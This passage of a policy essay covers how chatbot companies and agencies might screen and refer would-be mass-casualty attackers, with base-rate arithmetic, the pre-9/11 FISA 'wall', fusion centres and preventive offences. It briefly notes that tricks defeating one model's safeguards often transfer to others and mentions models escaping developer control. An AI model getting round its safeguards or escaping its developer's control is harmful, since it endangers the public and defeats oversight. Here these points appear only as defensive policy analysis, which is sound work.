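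### One hundred planners among a billion users

Even an excellent filter produces mostly false alarms when its target is very rare. In an invented example, a chatbot has one billion users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its software flags 90 per cent of the planners and 0.01 per cent of everyone else. Human reviewers then keep 90 per cent of the flagged planners and 1 per cent of the false alarms.

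| Stage (illustrative) | Real planners | Other users | Share who are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 0.00001% |
| Flagged by software | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Referred after human review | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |

The software correctly clears 9,999 of every 10,000 innocent users, but it still flags more than 1,000 innocent people for each planner. The reviewers remove 99 per cent of those innocent people, yet about 12 of every 13 people they refer have no plan to attack anyone. The software misses ten planners, and the reviewers miss another nine.

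Multiplying odds gives the same result. The initial odds that a user is a planner are about 1 to 10 million. A flag from the software multiplies them by 9,000, because the software is 9,000 times as likely to flag a planner (90 per cent) as anyone else (0.01 per cent). A reviewer's decision to refer multiplies them by 90, because a reviewer is 90 times as likely to refer a planner as anyone else. The final odds are 810,000 to 10 million, or about 1 to 12.

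The calculation assumes that the reviewers' error rates hold for the cases they receive. Rates measured on a random sample of users carry over only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's, both among planners and among innocent users. That is doubtful, because the software and the reviewers read the same words. A novelist who writes a convincing massacre may fool both for the same reason. If the reviewers kept 10 per cent of the false alarms instead of 1 per cent, they would refer 10,000 innocent users, and only 0.8 per cent of the users they referred would be planners.

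Mistakes that the software and the reviewers share can also help. The planners the software misses may be the guarded ones whom a reviewer would have missed anyway. If so, reviewers might recognise nearly all of the 90 it flags. A company can find out by testing its reviewers on cases the software has already flagged.

### What a lower threshold buys

Suppose the same 90 planners and 100,000 innocent users reach the reviewers, and the company can choose among three referral thresholds. These figures are invented too.

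| Threshold (illustrative) | Planners referred | Innocent users referred | Share who are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Middle | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Loose | 88 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

Lowering the referral threshold from strict to middle finds 36 more planners but also refers 900 more innocent people, or 25 for each additional planner. Lowering it again to the loose threshold finds only seven more planners and refers another 9,000 innocent people, or about 1,300 for each. No referral threshold can recover the ten planners whom the software never flagged.

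False referrals waste police time. Officers who have visited 100 harmless novelists will respond less urgently to the next referral, so a large number of weak referrals also makes the good ones less useful. The innocent user may suffer more, through a police visit, questions at work or time in custody. Screening also invades privacy. In the example, strangers read the conversations of 100,000 innocent people before anyone calls the police, whichever of the three thresholds is used. If people learn that a chatbot may report them, some will stop confiding in it, including angry people whom it might have persuaded to get help.

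The harm from a strict threshold is easier to picture, because any planner it misses may carry out an attack like the one in Tumbler Ridge. A rough calculation can compare this harm with that of false referrals. Suppose, again for illustration, that referring a real planner has a one-in-ten chance of preventing an attack that would kill eight people, and that society values each life at $10 million. The referral is then worth $8 million. If a false referral costs $20,000 in police time and harm to the person, it is worth accepting up to 400 of them to find one more planner. The middle threshold stays within that limit, but the loose one exceeds it.

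Anyone who values privacy more will get a stricter answer. The calculation is mainly useful for showing which facts matter, namely how likely the police are to stop an attack once they hear of it and how much they disturb an innocent person while investigating.

### A recipient that can check

A dedicated recipient can improve both by using evidence that the company never sees, such as earlier threats, a weapons licence or a report from a school. Suppose that these checks keep 90 per cent of the 81 planners and only 5 per cent of the 1,000 innocent users. About 73 planners and 50 innocent people remain, so nearly 60 per cent of the cases that go to investigators are real. The independence assumption is also safer here, because a novelist who writes about violence does not usually have a record of threatening people.

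Relying on records introduces its own bias, however. An 18-year-old may not have a record, and someone else may get a visit only because of an old, irrelevant conviction. The eight planners whom the checks screen out would fall below the threshold, and someone would still have to be responsible for their cases.

A desk check also disturbs an innocent person much less than a visit from a patrol. If a dedicated unit doubled the chance of stopping a real attack to one in five and cut the cost of a false referral to $5,000, up to 3,200 false referrals would be worth accepting for each extra planner. Even the loose threshold would then fall within that limit. At two hours a case, its 10,000 or so referrals would keep about a dozen people busy for a year. The same referrals would probably be a nuisance to police stations that had never seen one.

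OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of online child abuse. That is roughly 300 times the rate of OpenAI's police referrals over violence. Much of the difference arises because software can match known illegal images, whereas threats need interpretation, and because American law requires companies to report the child abuse material they find. But handling reports on that scale also requires an organisation whose job is to receive them.

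A unit of this kind could also ask the company for more information, within the legal limits on disclosure. In the Brazilian case, it might have asked for ChatGPT's replies. The unit could keep a credible case open for months without deciding whether the danger was imminent, and add to it any later report from a gaming platform or a gun shop.

The main risk is that companies would refer too many people to the dedicated track. A company that fears being sued over another attack like Tumbler Ridge has a strong reason to refer anyone who worries it, since a mistaken referral mostly burdens the police and the innocent user. The unit that receives referrals should therefore set the threshold together with the companies and tell each of them how many of its referrals proved useful. If one company's referrals are almost all groundless, the unit can ask it to tighten its criteria. The unit should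 also check a random sample of the cases that companies decided not to refer, because feedback on referrals would miss an account like the one OpenAI closed in June 2025 but did not refer.

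## Sharing information between the tracks

A specialist unit relies on other institutions for the information it needs to check a referral, and they rely on the unit to tell them which signs of a threat to look for. Separating the institutions makes it harder to share information in either direction. For example, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, might overhear a man in Ohio asking a chemist abroad about an ingredient of nerve gas, when a county detective already has a file on the same man for card fraud.

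The detective has no security clearance, so the agency can't show him the transcript. Even if it could, defence lawyers would ask where the evidence came from, and a judge might exclude a recording made under intelligence powers. Those powers are often looser than police powers, and privacy law limits how far detectives may benefit from them. An arrest could also expose the source, since the chemist would wonder how the police knew. And the two organisations compete for money and credit, so neither gains much by handing over its best lead.

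The best-documented failure to share information is the "wall" that developed between intelligence and criminal investigation in the United States. It began as a protection for citizens, but by 2001 it kept FBI agents from information they were allowed to have. Ordinary agencies can also fail to share information, as they did before the Southport attack.

### Where the wall came from

The FBI has both hunted spies and investigated crimes since the 1930s. From 1956 to 1971 it ran a covert programme against domestic groups and dissidents, and it spied on political figures such as Martin Luther King. After Congress and the press exposed this in the 1970s, the share of Americans with a highly favourable view of the bureau fell from 84 to 37 per cent, according to *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report.

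Congress responded in 1978 with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which set up a secret court to approve wiretaps on foreign powers and their agents. To tap a phone in a criminal case, investigators must show probable cause that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit a listed crime. Under FISA they must instead show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An order against an American could run for 90 days, compared with 30 for a criminal wiretap.

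A prosecutor short of evidence might therefore be tempted to use the intelligence route. To prevent this, courts approved FISA surveillance only if its "primary purpose" was to gather foreign intelligence. If prosecution became the main purpose, the FISA court could stop the surveillance and a trial judge could exclude the evidence.

The case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, made this an urgent worry in 1994. FBI agents had consulted prosecutors so often that Justice Department lawyers feared a judge would find that the agents had misused their warrants. Ames pleaded guilty, so no judge had to decide. According to *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe, 2004), a study by a lawyer on the 9/11 Commission's staff, Richard Scruggs, who ran the department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review, then proposed separating the lawyers and agents on intelligence cases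 from those on criminal cases. His office, which took warrant applications to the FISA court, would control what passed between the two groups.

Attorney General Janet Reno issued formal procedures in July 1995, after a working group had rejected much of that plan. The FBI had to notify the department's Criminal Division whenever an intelligence investigation turned up facts that "reasonably indicate" a significant federal crime. Prosecutors could give advice on keeping a prosecution possible, but could not direct the intelligence investigation. The procedures did not limit what FBI agents could tell each other or cover information from the CIA or the NSA.

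### How practice became stricter than the rules

Scruggs's office acted as gatekeeper anyway. FBI agents asked it for permission to approach prosecutors, and it usually advised against it. The bureau's deputy director, Robert Bryant, warned agents that too much sharing could be a "career stopper". He wrongly believed that the procedures required the office's approval.

Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 found that the FBI was not sharing information as the procedures required. Senior officials already knew this in 1997, when a working group considered asking Reno to restate the rules but saw little sense in issuing a memo whose message was "And I really mean it this time." In late 2000 Reno twice turned down a reform because the gatekeeping office had not agreed to it.

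Each person involved had good reason to be cautious. Agents could lose a warrant, a conviction or their job by sharing too much, but would probably never hear about it if they shared too little. The lawyers had the same incentive because they had to appear before the FISA court again the following week.

The court added its own restrictions after learning in 2000 of many errors in past applications, particularly about parallel criminal investigations. It barred anyone from passing information from surveillance related to Osama bin Laden to prosecutors, or to agents on related criminal cases, without its permission. Everyone who saw the material had to sign a form acknowledging the limits. One FBI supervisor called the form "a contempt letter". Agents began to apply the same limits to unrelated cases.

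The NSA went further. Only a minority of its reports on bin Laden drew on surveillance that arguably came under the FISA rules, but separating them from the rest would have been a nuisance. So from December 1999 the agency put a warning on all of them not to share them with criminal investigators unless the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review agreed.

### The search for Khalid al Mihdhar

In January 2000 the CIA tracked Khalid al Mihdhar, a suspected terrorist, to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and then lost him. On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst showed three photographs from that meeting to agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of an American warship, the USS Cole. The agents asked why anyone had been following the men in them. The analyst had read NSA reports that partly answered the question, but she did not mention them because they carried the warning against sharing their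 contents with criminal investigators. A CIA analyst in the room knew that Mihdhar had an American visa and that his companion, Nawaf al Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles, but nobody asked him and he did not volunteer it.

Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and landed in New York on 4 July. In late August the FBI analyst and a colleague worked out that he was probably still in the country. The analyst sent the New York office a request to find him, marked "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. When one of the Cole investigators wanted to join the search, she told him that the wall excluded criminal agents and that he should destroy his copy of the request. He wrote back that "someday someone will die". The NSA, however, had already agreed to let criminal agents have its information.

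The search went to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. On 11 September he sent a request for help to Los Angeles. Mihdhar and Hazmi were among the hijackers that morning. The 9/11 Commission found that everyone involved had been confused about the rules. It thought a better-resourced search, with some luck, might have found the two men, who were using their real names.

John Ashcroft, who succeeded Reno, blamed the 1995 procedures and an earlier memo signed by her deputy, Jamie Gorelick. Grewe shows that neither applied to the facts about Mihdhar, which came from the NSA, the CIA, the State Department and the immigration service. The memo covered two specific cases in New York, and the procedures covered only what the FBI learned in its own intelligence investigations. The argument depends on what the documents covered, and Grewe is convincing on that point, although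 Ashcroft's supporters had some reason to distrust a defence from the staff of the 9/11 Commission, since Gorelick was by then one of its members.

Ashcroft was still partly right, because the procedures had started the habits that did the damage. A planner who writes a sensible sharing rule should expect frightened staff to apply a stricter one. Those staff need someone they can call who has the authority to approve a request to share.

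### Taking the wall down

In October 2001 Congress passed the Patriot Act, which required only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose" of the surveillance and explicitly allowed intelligence officers to consult law enforcement officers. But the FISA court kept much of the wall in place. In 2002 it barred law enforcement officials from recommending surveillance and required that the gatekeeping office be invited whenever the FBI and prosecutors met to coordinate such cases.

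The government appealed, for the first time in the act's history. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review held in *In re Sealed Case* (2002) that neither FISA nor the Constitution required these restrictions. The judges found it "puzzling" that the Justice Department had ever read the 1978 act so narrowly, since terrorism and spying are crimes and prosecution is one way to stop them. Civil liberties groups and defence lawyers argued that the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, still required an ordinary warrant when the main aim was prosecution. The court disagreed, partly because FISA has its own safeguards, such as approval by a judge and certification by a senior official.

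Under the ruling, the government still may not use FISA merely to collect evidence of past crimes for a trial, or to investigate "wholly unrelated ordinary crimes". Investigators may treat a bank robbery as part of a terrorist plot if the terrorists committed it to pay for a bomb, but they may not go to the FISA court to catch a suspected spy's neighbour who is cheating on his taxes. They may pass on evidence of an ordinary crime that they come across by accident.

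### Task forces and fusion centres

A joint terrorism task force avoids the problem of sharing files between agencies by having their staff work in the same place. The FBI runs it, and police forces and other agencies lend it officers. The first opened in New York in 1980, and there were 34 by September 2001. Many were short of staff because local agencies saw little to gain from lending someone full time. There are now about 200.

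The Minneapolis task force showed in August 2001 what the arrangement can do. An FBI agent suspected that Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747, might hijack a plane. The agent was not sure he could hold Moussaoui on a criminal charge. But Moussaoui had overstayed his visa, so the immigration service, which had a representative on the task force, arrested him the day after the FBI opened its case. FBI headquarters then spent weeks considering whether it could get a FISA warrant to search his laptop. In the meantime, it told the field office not to open a criminal case, because doing so might make the FISA court less willing to grant the warrant.

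Fusion centres share information more broadly, bringing together what police, federal agencies and private companies know about threats. States and large cities run them with federal grants. They date from 2003, and the 9/11 Commission later recommended an information network that would also connect different governments.

In 2012 a Senate subcommittee published a harsh report on the fusion centres. It examined 610 draft intelligence reports that federal officers at the centres had filed over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. The Department of Homeland Security had cancelled 188 of them, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken privacy rules. Only 94 of the unclassified reports it published had any connection with terrorism. The investigators "could identify nothing that uncovered a terrorist threat", as the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-terror data centers criticized* (2012)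 reported. The department could not say how much it had spent on the centres since 2003, and estimated the total at between $289 million and $1.4 billion.

Officials replied that the centres had helped to uncover a 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. The subcommittee's parent committee agreed, crediting the centres with a significant role in many recent terrorism cases. Dansky (2012), in *Senate Homeland Security Committee Misses the Mark*, objected on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union. The two sides were partly talking about different things, because a centre can help police with a case without sending Washington a useful report. Still, a body set up to detect terrorists should be able to identify some that it was the first to detect.

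Later evaluations have not settled the matter. The centres scored about 92 out of 100 on average in the federal assessment for 2013, according to *Information Sharing*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. The score mostly shows that they had suitable policies and procedures, and does not measure whether anyone was safer.

Mike Sena, president of the centres' association, told a House committee in February 2026 that more than 3,200 people work in 80 centres. He described how, days before that month's Super Bowl, analysts in Sacramento noticed a man announcing online that he would fly a drone over the stadium. The man had dropped objects from a drone there in 2017. The analysts warned colleagues near the stadium, and police seized the drone. Sena also admitted that tips arrive by many routes, with no single reliable process to bring them together, and that federal systems do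 not fully connect with local ones. He said several sharing platforms were running at once during the Super Bowl.

Sena represents the centres, so his admissions deserve more weight than his praise. His examples, which also include work against human trafficking, suggest that fusion centres are good at coordinating everyday policing across county lines. That coordination is worth paying for, but the examples are weak evidence that the centres would catch a patient group making a chemical weapon. In *Written Statement of Joseph Mabin*, from the same hearing record, Mabin (2026) identifies a problem that better computers would not solve. Mabin, a deputy police chief in Kansas City, thinks finding and passing on information that people can act on is harder than connecting the systems.

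### When everyone has the file

Sharing everything with everyone also fails. Several people at the CIA's bin Laden unit opened the March 2000 cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, and none of them acted on it. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote a memo warning that bin Laden might be sending students to American flying schools. He addressed it to managers at headquarters, who did not see it until after the attacks. More recipients would not have helped, because each could assume that another was dealing with it. A specific person has to be responsible for following up on the information and have enough time to read it.

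Wide sharing also spreads mistakes. A single officer can correct a groundless suspicion recorded by one police force, but once 80 centres have copied the entry, the subject may be questioned at traffic stops for years without learning why. The abuses of the Hoover years happened inside one agency, whereas a network lets many more officials look up a neighbour or a political opponent. The California State Auditor is about to examine whether the state's fusion centres obey the law and who can see sensitive personal information in them, according to its *California Fusion Centers*.

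The wall's designers were therefore right to worry about what officials might do with the information, but they made the mistake of restricting contact between people. A rule on how officials use the information is narrower. It lets a detective learn that a fraud suspect has asked about nerve gas, but forbids him to search the intercepts for more fraud.

### Patterns up, indicators down

The specialists need people who see ordinary life to pass suspicious patterns up to them, such as an odd purchase, a break-in at a laboratory, or a customer who keeps changing his story. When this fails, it is usually because busy people do not report what they see, or report it to someone who has no time to read it. Secrecy is a minor obstacle, since most of this information is unclassified.

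Police and companies need indicators from the mass-casualty track that they can act on, but they rarely need to know where an indicator came from. The FBI's terrorist watchlist therefore includes names, birth dates, photographs and fingerprints extracted from a classified database, but leaves out the secret reasons for listing each person. When an officer checks a driver's name, she may receive an alert with instructions to call the FBI's Threat Screening Center without telling the driver why. An analyst there establishes whether the driver is the person on the list and may ask for details such as a description of the car. The unclassified alert thus leads the officer to report information back to the mass-casualty track.

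Information flows less reliably from police back to the FBI. According to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026), 12 of the 26 law enforcement bodies that auditors asked in four states said their officers did not consistently report encounters with people on the watchlist. The four states do not represent the country, but they were among those with the most reported encounters. The FBI had no plan for explaining the reporting policy to police and no process for checking whether states taught it. It has agreed to fix both.

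A downward indicator also has to suit the person who will use it. Before September 2001, the State Department listed about 60,000 known and suspected terrorists, while the aviation regulator's no-fly list had 12 names. The regulator had access to some of the larger list but apparently found it too hard to use. Border inspectors checked travellers against a watchlist without knowing that one of its purposes was to catch terrorists.

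Intelligence agencies use a tear line for this. The author of a secret report writes a short version below a line, leaving out anything that would identify the source, and the recipient can pass on that part alone. In the Ohio example, the short version might include a request that chemical suppliers report any small new business that orders a certain compound and wants to pay in cash. The tip about the intercepted call would stay above the line. A request that suppliers merely be vigilant would fully protect the source but be too vague to be useful.

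### What AI developers can tell one another

AI companies need to share information in both directions too. A would-be poisoner who is refused by one chatbot can try another, and a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that all its members had signed an information-sharing agreement. It covers weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempted misuse, and capabilities that could endanger the public. The Forum's main concerns are CBRN weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The agreement is voluntary and does not include developers outside the Forum.

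Antitrust law makes the companies' lawyers nervous because the members are competitors. A technical warning about a safeguard is unlikely to cause trouble. A shared blacklist of customers is riskier because it could look like a boycott, and so is any exchange that reveals a rival's release dates. Congress removed much of this doubt for cybersecurity in 2015, when it gave companies that share "cyber threat indicators" an antitrust exemption and protection from lawsuits, provided they first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The law fits a piece of malicious code much better than a conversation about growing a pathogen. It also lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 before Congress renewed it temporarily.

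Privacy law matters more when a company wants to tell the government about a user. The Stored Communications Act generally bars American providers of messaging and storage services from voluntarily disclosing the content of communications. It is unclear how far the act covers chatbots, but a careful lawyer would plan for the possibility that it does. One exception allows disclosure when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it without delay. That exception is hard to apply to a plot that is still months away, which may be one reason OpenAI's threshold for referrals included the word "imminent".

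Classification makes it harder for the government to help AI companies. A company that wants to stop its model from assisting a bomb-maker needs to know which questions are dangerous, but the list of those questions may itself be secret. In August 2025, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that runs the nuclear search team, described a way round this. The agency gave the company a set of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from questions about power stations or medicine. It wrote them at a level the company's engineers could see, so the engineers could use them without learning the secrets behind them. Together, the agency and the company built a classifier that sorted conversations with 96 per cent accuracy in early tests.

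California's reporting rules for AI developers would not cover an account like the Tumbler Ridge attacker's. Since January 2026 the state has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency office within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law covers failures such as a model escaping its developer's control and hurting someone. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre for sharing information about AI security threats, and others have proposed an AI threat fusion centre. A new centre would face the same legal limits unless Congress changed them.

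### A minimum agreement

Two institutions can start with one page. The deadlines here are illustrative.

| Term | Upward, to the specialist unit | Downward, from the specialist unit |
|---|---|---|
| What | Conduct that worries the sender, and why it is unusual | An indicator, and what to do on seeing it |
| Form | Unclassified; names a person only if the case meets the referral threshold | Unclassified; no mention of the source; an expiry date |
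| How fast | Within an hour if danger is immediate, otherwise two working days | The same day for a specific threat, monthly for general patterns |
| To whom | One desk that always has someone on duty | A named contact who can act on it, and a deputy |
| Reply | Receipt the same day; "known", "useful", "groundless" or a question within two weeks | Number of matches and false alarms each month |

The agreement should require anyone who thinks a rule forbids sharing to name the rule and call a duty lawyer, who must answer within an hour in urgent cases and within a day otherwise. Every restriction on a document should include the phone number of someone who can lift it. If the lawyer refuses permission to share, the caller can appeal to a single senior official responsible for both tracks.

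A second clause should limit how the recipient uses personal information. The recipient may use it to prevent a mass-casualty attack and may pass on evidence of another serious crime found by chance, but may not search the material for ordinary offences. If no investigation opens within a year, the recipient must delete the names. An outside auditor should check a sample of searches, because people will rarely know enough about searches of their records to complain.

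The two institutions should also test the agreement with invented cases, including one in which the crucial fact is in a document marked "do not share". In June 2001 the FBI analyst could have asked the NSA for permission to share before she travelled to New York, or in the days after the meeting. She first asked in late August, and the NSA agreed.

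## Giving the track legal powers and limiting them

A specialist unit that hears of a plot still needs legal grounds to stop it, and much of what an attacker does beforehand is lawful. Anyone may write a plan, rent a garage or buy castor beans. In English law, a person acting alone commits attempted murder only by going beyond mere preparation. This rule protects people who fantasise about a killing and then change their minds. But it also means that police sometimes intervene too late, and thousands of people could die if the attacker uses a nerve agent in a crowded station.

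Legislatures have therefore given the mass-casualty track powers to act earlier. They have created offences of possession and preparation, required people who handle dangerous materials to get licences and accept inspections, allowed surveillance on intelligence grounds, and let officials seize goods in transit. These powers would also help against ordinary crimes, such as drug dealing or an attack by a jealous spouse, so investigators working on those cases are tempted to use them.

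### Crimes that need no victim

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio with training in microbiology, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post, and the supplier sent them. American law already made it a crime to hold a biological agent for use as a weapon, but prosecutors could not show that Harris meant to use it. They charged him instead with fraud for lying to the supplier about his laboratory, and he got probation.

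Congress closed the gap in stages. In 1996 it told health officials to regulate shipments of the most dangerous pathogens. The Patriot Act of 2001 made it a crime to possess a biological agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors no longer have to prove a plan to attack. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or life if they prove that the agent was for use as a weapon.

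A possession offence can also lead investigators to pursue a harmless person. In 2004 Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, called the emergency services when his wife died in her sleep. Police noticed the bacterial cultures he used in artworks about biotechnology, and the FBI searched the house. The bacteria were harmless. Prosecutors brought no weapons charge but charged him with mail and wire fraud over how he had obtained the cultures. A judge dismissed the case in 2008.

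In Britain, it is a crime to possess any article for a purpose connected with terrorism, or to do anything at all in preparation for a terrorist act, including writing a plan. Jonathan Hall, the country's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, describes these offences in *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack* (2025), which the government commissioned after the attack.

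Some offences do not depend on motive. Prosecutors charged AR, the Southport attacker, with possessing an al-Qaeda manual under terrorism law and with producing ricin under the Biological Weapons Act 1974, and neither charge required them to prove that he was acting for a cause.

### Licences, surveillance and parcels

Licensing lets officials check people they do not suspect of anything. An American laboratory that wants to keep anthrax must register with the government, submit its staff to FBI background checks and admit inspectors. British laboratories that hold listed pathogens must notify the Home Office and follow police security advice. A member of the British public needs a licence to buy certain explosive ingredients and poisons, and shops must report suspicious purchases of them.

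Governments struggle to control materials that have many innocent buyers. AR made his ricin from castor beans, which gardeners plant for their foliage. In May 2026 the Home Office finished a review of castor bean sales, which looked at bulk purchases and at both voluntary and compulsory controls. Ministers asked for more work on the options. A cap on the number of beans per sale would be cheap, but a patient buyer could get around it by placing several orders.

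American intelligence investigators can tap phones under FISA's looser rules. British terrorism law lets police hold a suspect for up to 14 days before charge, compared with four for other serious crimes, and question travellers at ports without any suspicion.

Officials can seize a weapon at the border before they know much about the buyer. Export licensing gives them one reason to stop a shipment, and American law also lets them seize and destroy a biological weapon without a warrant in an emergency. Ordinary parcel checks help too. Kyle Davies, a British teenager fascinated by mass shootings, ordered a pistol and ammunition on the dark web. Officials in the United States intercepted the package, and British officers received a tip-off. According to Hall, Davies had priced equipment for a massacre and drawn up a budget of more than £10,000. A jury convicted him of possessing firearms and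 ammunition with intent to endanger life.

### The lone planner

Davies was easier to convict because he had tried to buy a gun. Two boys in Northallerton who plotted to kill pupils and teachers at their school could also be prosecuted, because an agreement between two people to commit murder is a conspiracy. Hall found a gap in the law for someone who plans alone, has no political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and has not yet come close to an attack. If police raided his home and found careful handwritten plans for a massacre, they could not prosecute him for making them. Keeping a weapon at home was not a crime either, with a few exceptions, mainly firearms.

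Conspiracy, weapons and poison offences already cover many plans for attacks without an ideology. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood therefore overstated the gap in the law when she told MPs in her April 2026 statement, *The Southport Inquiry*, that there was "no crime on the statute book" for planning such an attack. A new offence might not have changed much in AR's case, since the police who found him on the bus in 2022 could already have arrested him.

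Hall recommends a new offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, for anyone who intends to kill two or more people and does anything to prepare. He would not limit it to especially cruel methods. He admits that such offences give the authorities great power, because police, prosecutors and juries have to judge a person's intentions from behaviour that may be innocent or mere boasting.

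The threshold of two victims is easy to prove but has little to do with mass casualties. It would cover a man who plans to kill his former wife and her new partner. He deserves to go to prison, but if every such case went to the specialist unit, domestic violence would take up much of its time. The unit should therefore use a different threshold for referrals than the one that defines the crime.

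Hall rejects the simpler remedy of redefining terrorism to include all extreme violence. Many powers depend on the legal definition, so changing it would alter them all. Police could detain more people for 14 days, and people who swapped violent war footage might be prosecuted for encouraging terrorism. Bereaved families would ask why MI5 had not been watching every violent fantasist. Hall also sees no need to extend the investigative powers, because police who find a plan for a massacre can usually suspect terrorism, and so use those powers, until they learn the motive.

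By July 2026, sixteen months after Hall's report, the government had still not legislated for the new offence. Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, had announced it a year earlier, according to the BBC's *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier*. In *Terrorism*, a written answer to Parliament in January 2026, justice minister Alex Davies-Jones (2026) strongly supported the idea but cited "difficult legal and ethical issues". The UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) then assigned the Southport measures to a National Security Bill, and the Home Office's July response promised legislation in the current session of Parliament.

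That session began on 13 May 2026. Sessions usually last about a year, and unfinished bills generally lapse at the end unless MPs vote to carry them over (Ghazi, 2026, *What is Before Parliament?*). Andy Burnham's government, which first faced Parliament in September, therefore has a loose deadline of around May 2027 for passing bills.

The National Security Bill is separate from the National Security (State Threats) Act 2026, which has already passed and deals with organisations linked to foreign powers. The Act also follows a recommendation by Hall, according to the UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026). Ministers introduced it on 9 June, and the Commons was considering the Lords' amendments by 6 July, as the papers listed on UK Parliament's *National Security (State Threats) Act 2026* (2026) show. Parliament can evidently move fast on national security,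 so the delay to the offence of planning a mass killing is probably due more to the drafting problems and ministers' priorities than to procedure.

### A chemical weapon on a door handle

The case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, shows what can happen when a legal definition is broad. American prosecutors charged her under the 1998 law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law forbids anyone to possess or use a chemical weapon, and it counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its purpose is peaceful or otherwise permitted. It defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, with no minimum quantity or number of victims.

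Bond had learned that her friend Myrlinda Haynes was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought another chemical online. Between November 2006 and June 2007 she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on her car door, letterbox and door handle. Haynes usually saw the powder and avoided it, but once she burned her thumb and rinsed it with water.

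Haynes had called the local police repeatedly, but they did little. Federal postal inspectors took up the case because it involved a letterbox, and their cameras recorded Bond. Prosecutors charged her with stealing mail and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal, and received six years in prison.

In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the chemical weapons conviction could not stand. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six, held that Congress had not made clear that it meant the law to cover a local assault of this kind, which state law already punished. He pointed out that under the government's reading, a parent who poisoned a child's goldfish with vinegar would be using a chemical weapon. The other three, led by Antonin Scalia, thought the text plainly covered what Bond had done but that Congress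 had no constitutional power to make it a crime.

Scalia's reading of the text was the stronger one. Roberts read the law more narrowly than its text, which left prosecutors to guess how many potential victims, or how dangerous a chemical, would be enough for it to apply. But the law remained usable. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had repeatedly scattered mercury around a hospital in Albany, including on food in its cafeteria.

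By bringing a case that a county court could have handled, federal prosecutors also put at risk part of the legal basis for chemical weapons control. Bond's lawyers attacked Congress's authority to carry out treaties through domestic criminal law, and three justices were ready to limit it.

### Secret searches for drugs

Figures on searches under the Patriot Act show how a power that politicians promote for fighting terrorism spreads to other crimes. Section 213 of the Act lets a judge approve a search that the occupant learns about only later. Agents can enter an empty house, take photographs and leave. They must normally tell the occupant within 30 days, but a judge can extend the delay. To get the warrant, they need probable cause, as for any search warrant, and a good reason to delay notice, such as a risk that the suspect will flee or destroy evidence.

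Since 2006 Congress has required the federal courts to report how often investigators use the power, and for which offences. The Administrative Office of the US Courts published these totals, which include requests to extend a delay:

| Fiscal year | All requests | Drug cases | Terrorism cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 (76%) | 37 (0.9%) |
| 2011 | 6,775 | 5,093 (75%) | 31 (0.5%) |
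| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 (84%) | 51 (0.5%) |

Requests to use the power in drug cases tripled in three years, while requests in terrorism cases rose by 14. Civil liberties groups treat this as proof that the government misled the public about what the power was for. The government's defenders have a good answer on the law. Investigators were using the power as Congress had written it, since Section 213 covers any federal crime and a judge had to approve each search. Some courts had also approved such searches before 2001.

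The criticism is stronger when applied to the debate in Congress. Congress passed the act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September, and few members can have thought they were voting mainly on drug searches. If secret searches are justified against drug dealers, a government should be able to win support for them in an open debate.

Similarly, in October 2008 the British Treasury used the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 to freeze the British assets of Landsbanki, a failing Icelandic bank, which it could do because the act's freezing power also covered threats to the economy. Misuse of the power to question travellers has been rarer, in Hall's experience. He names one case, in which police stopped Ernest Moret, a French publisher, in London in 2023 and questioned him about protests in France.

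### Narrow powers and the gaps they leave

The argument for keeping exceptional powers narrow is that a society may accept secret searches or 14 days' detention to prevent thousands of deaths, but once police use the same powers against burglars, more innocent people are affected and fewer lives are at stake in each case. Courts and voters may then withdraw the powers altogether, as nearly happened in Bond's case.

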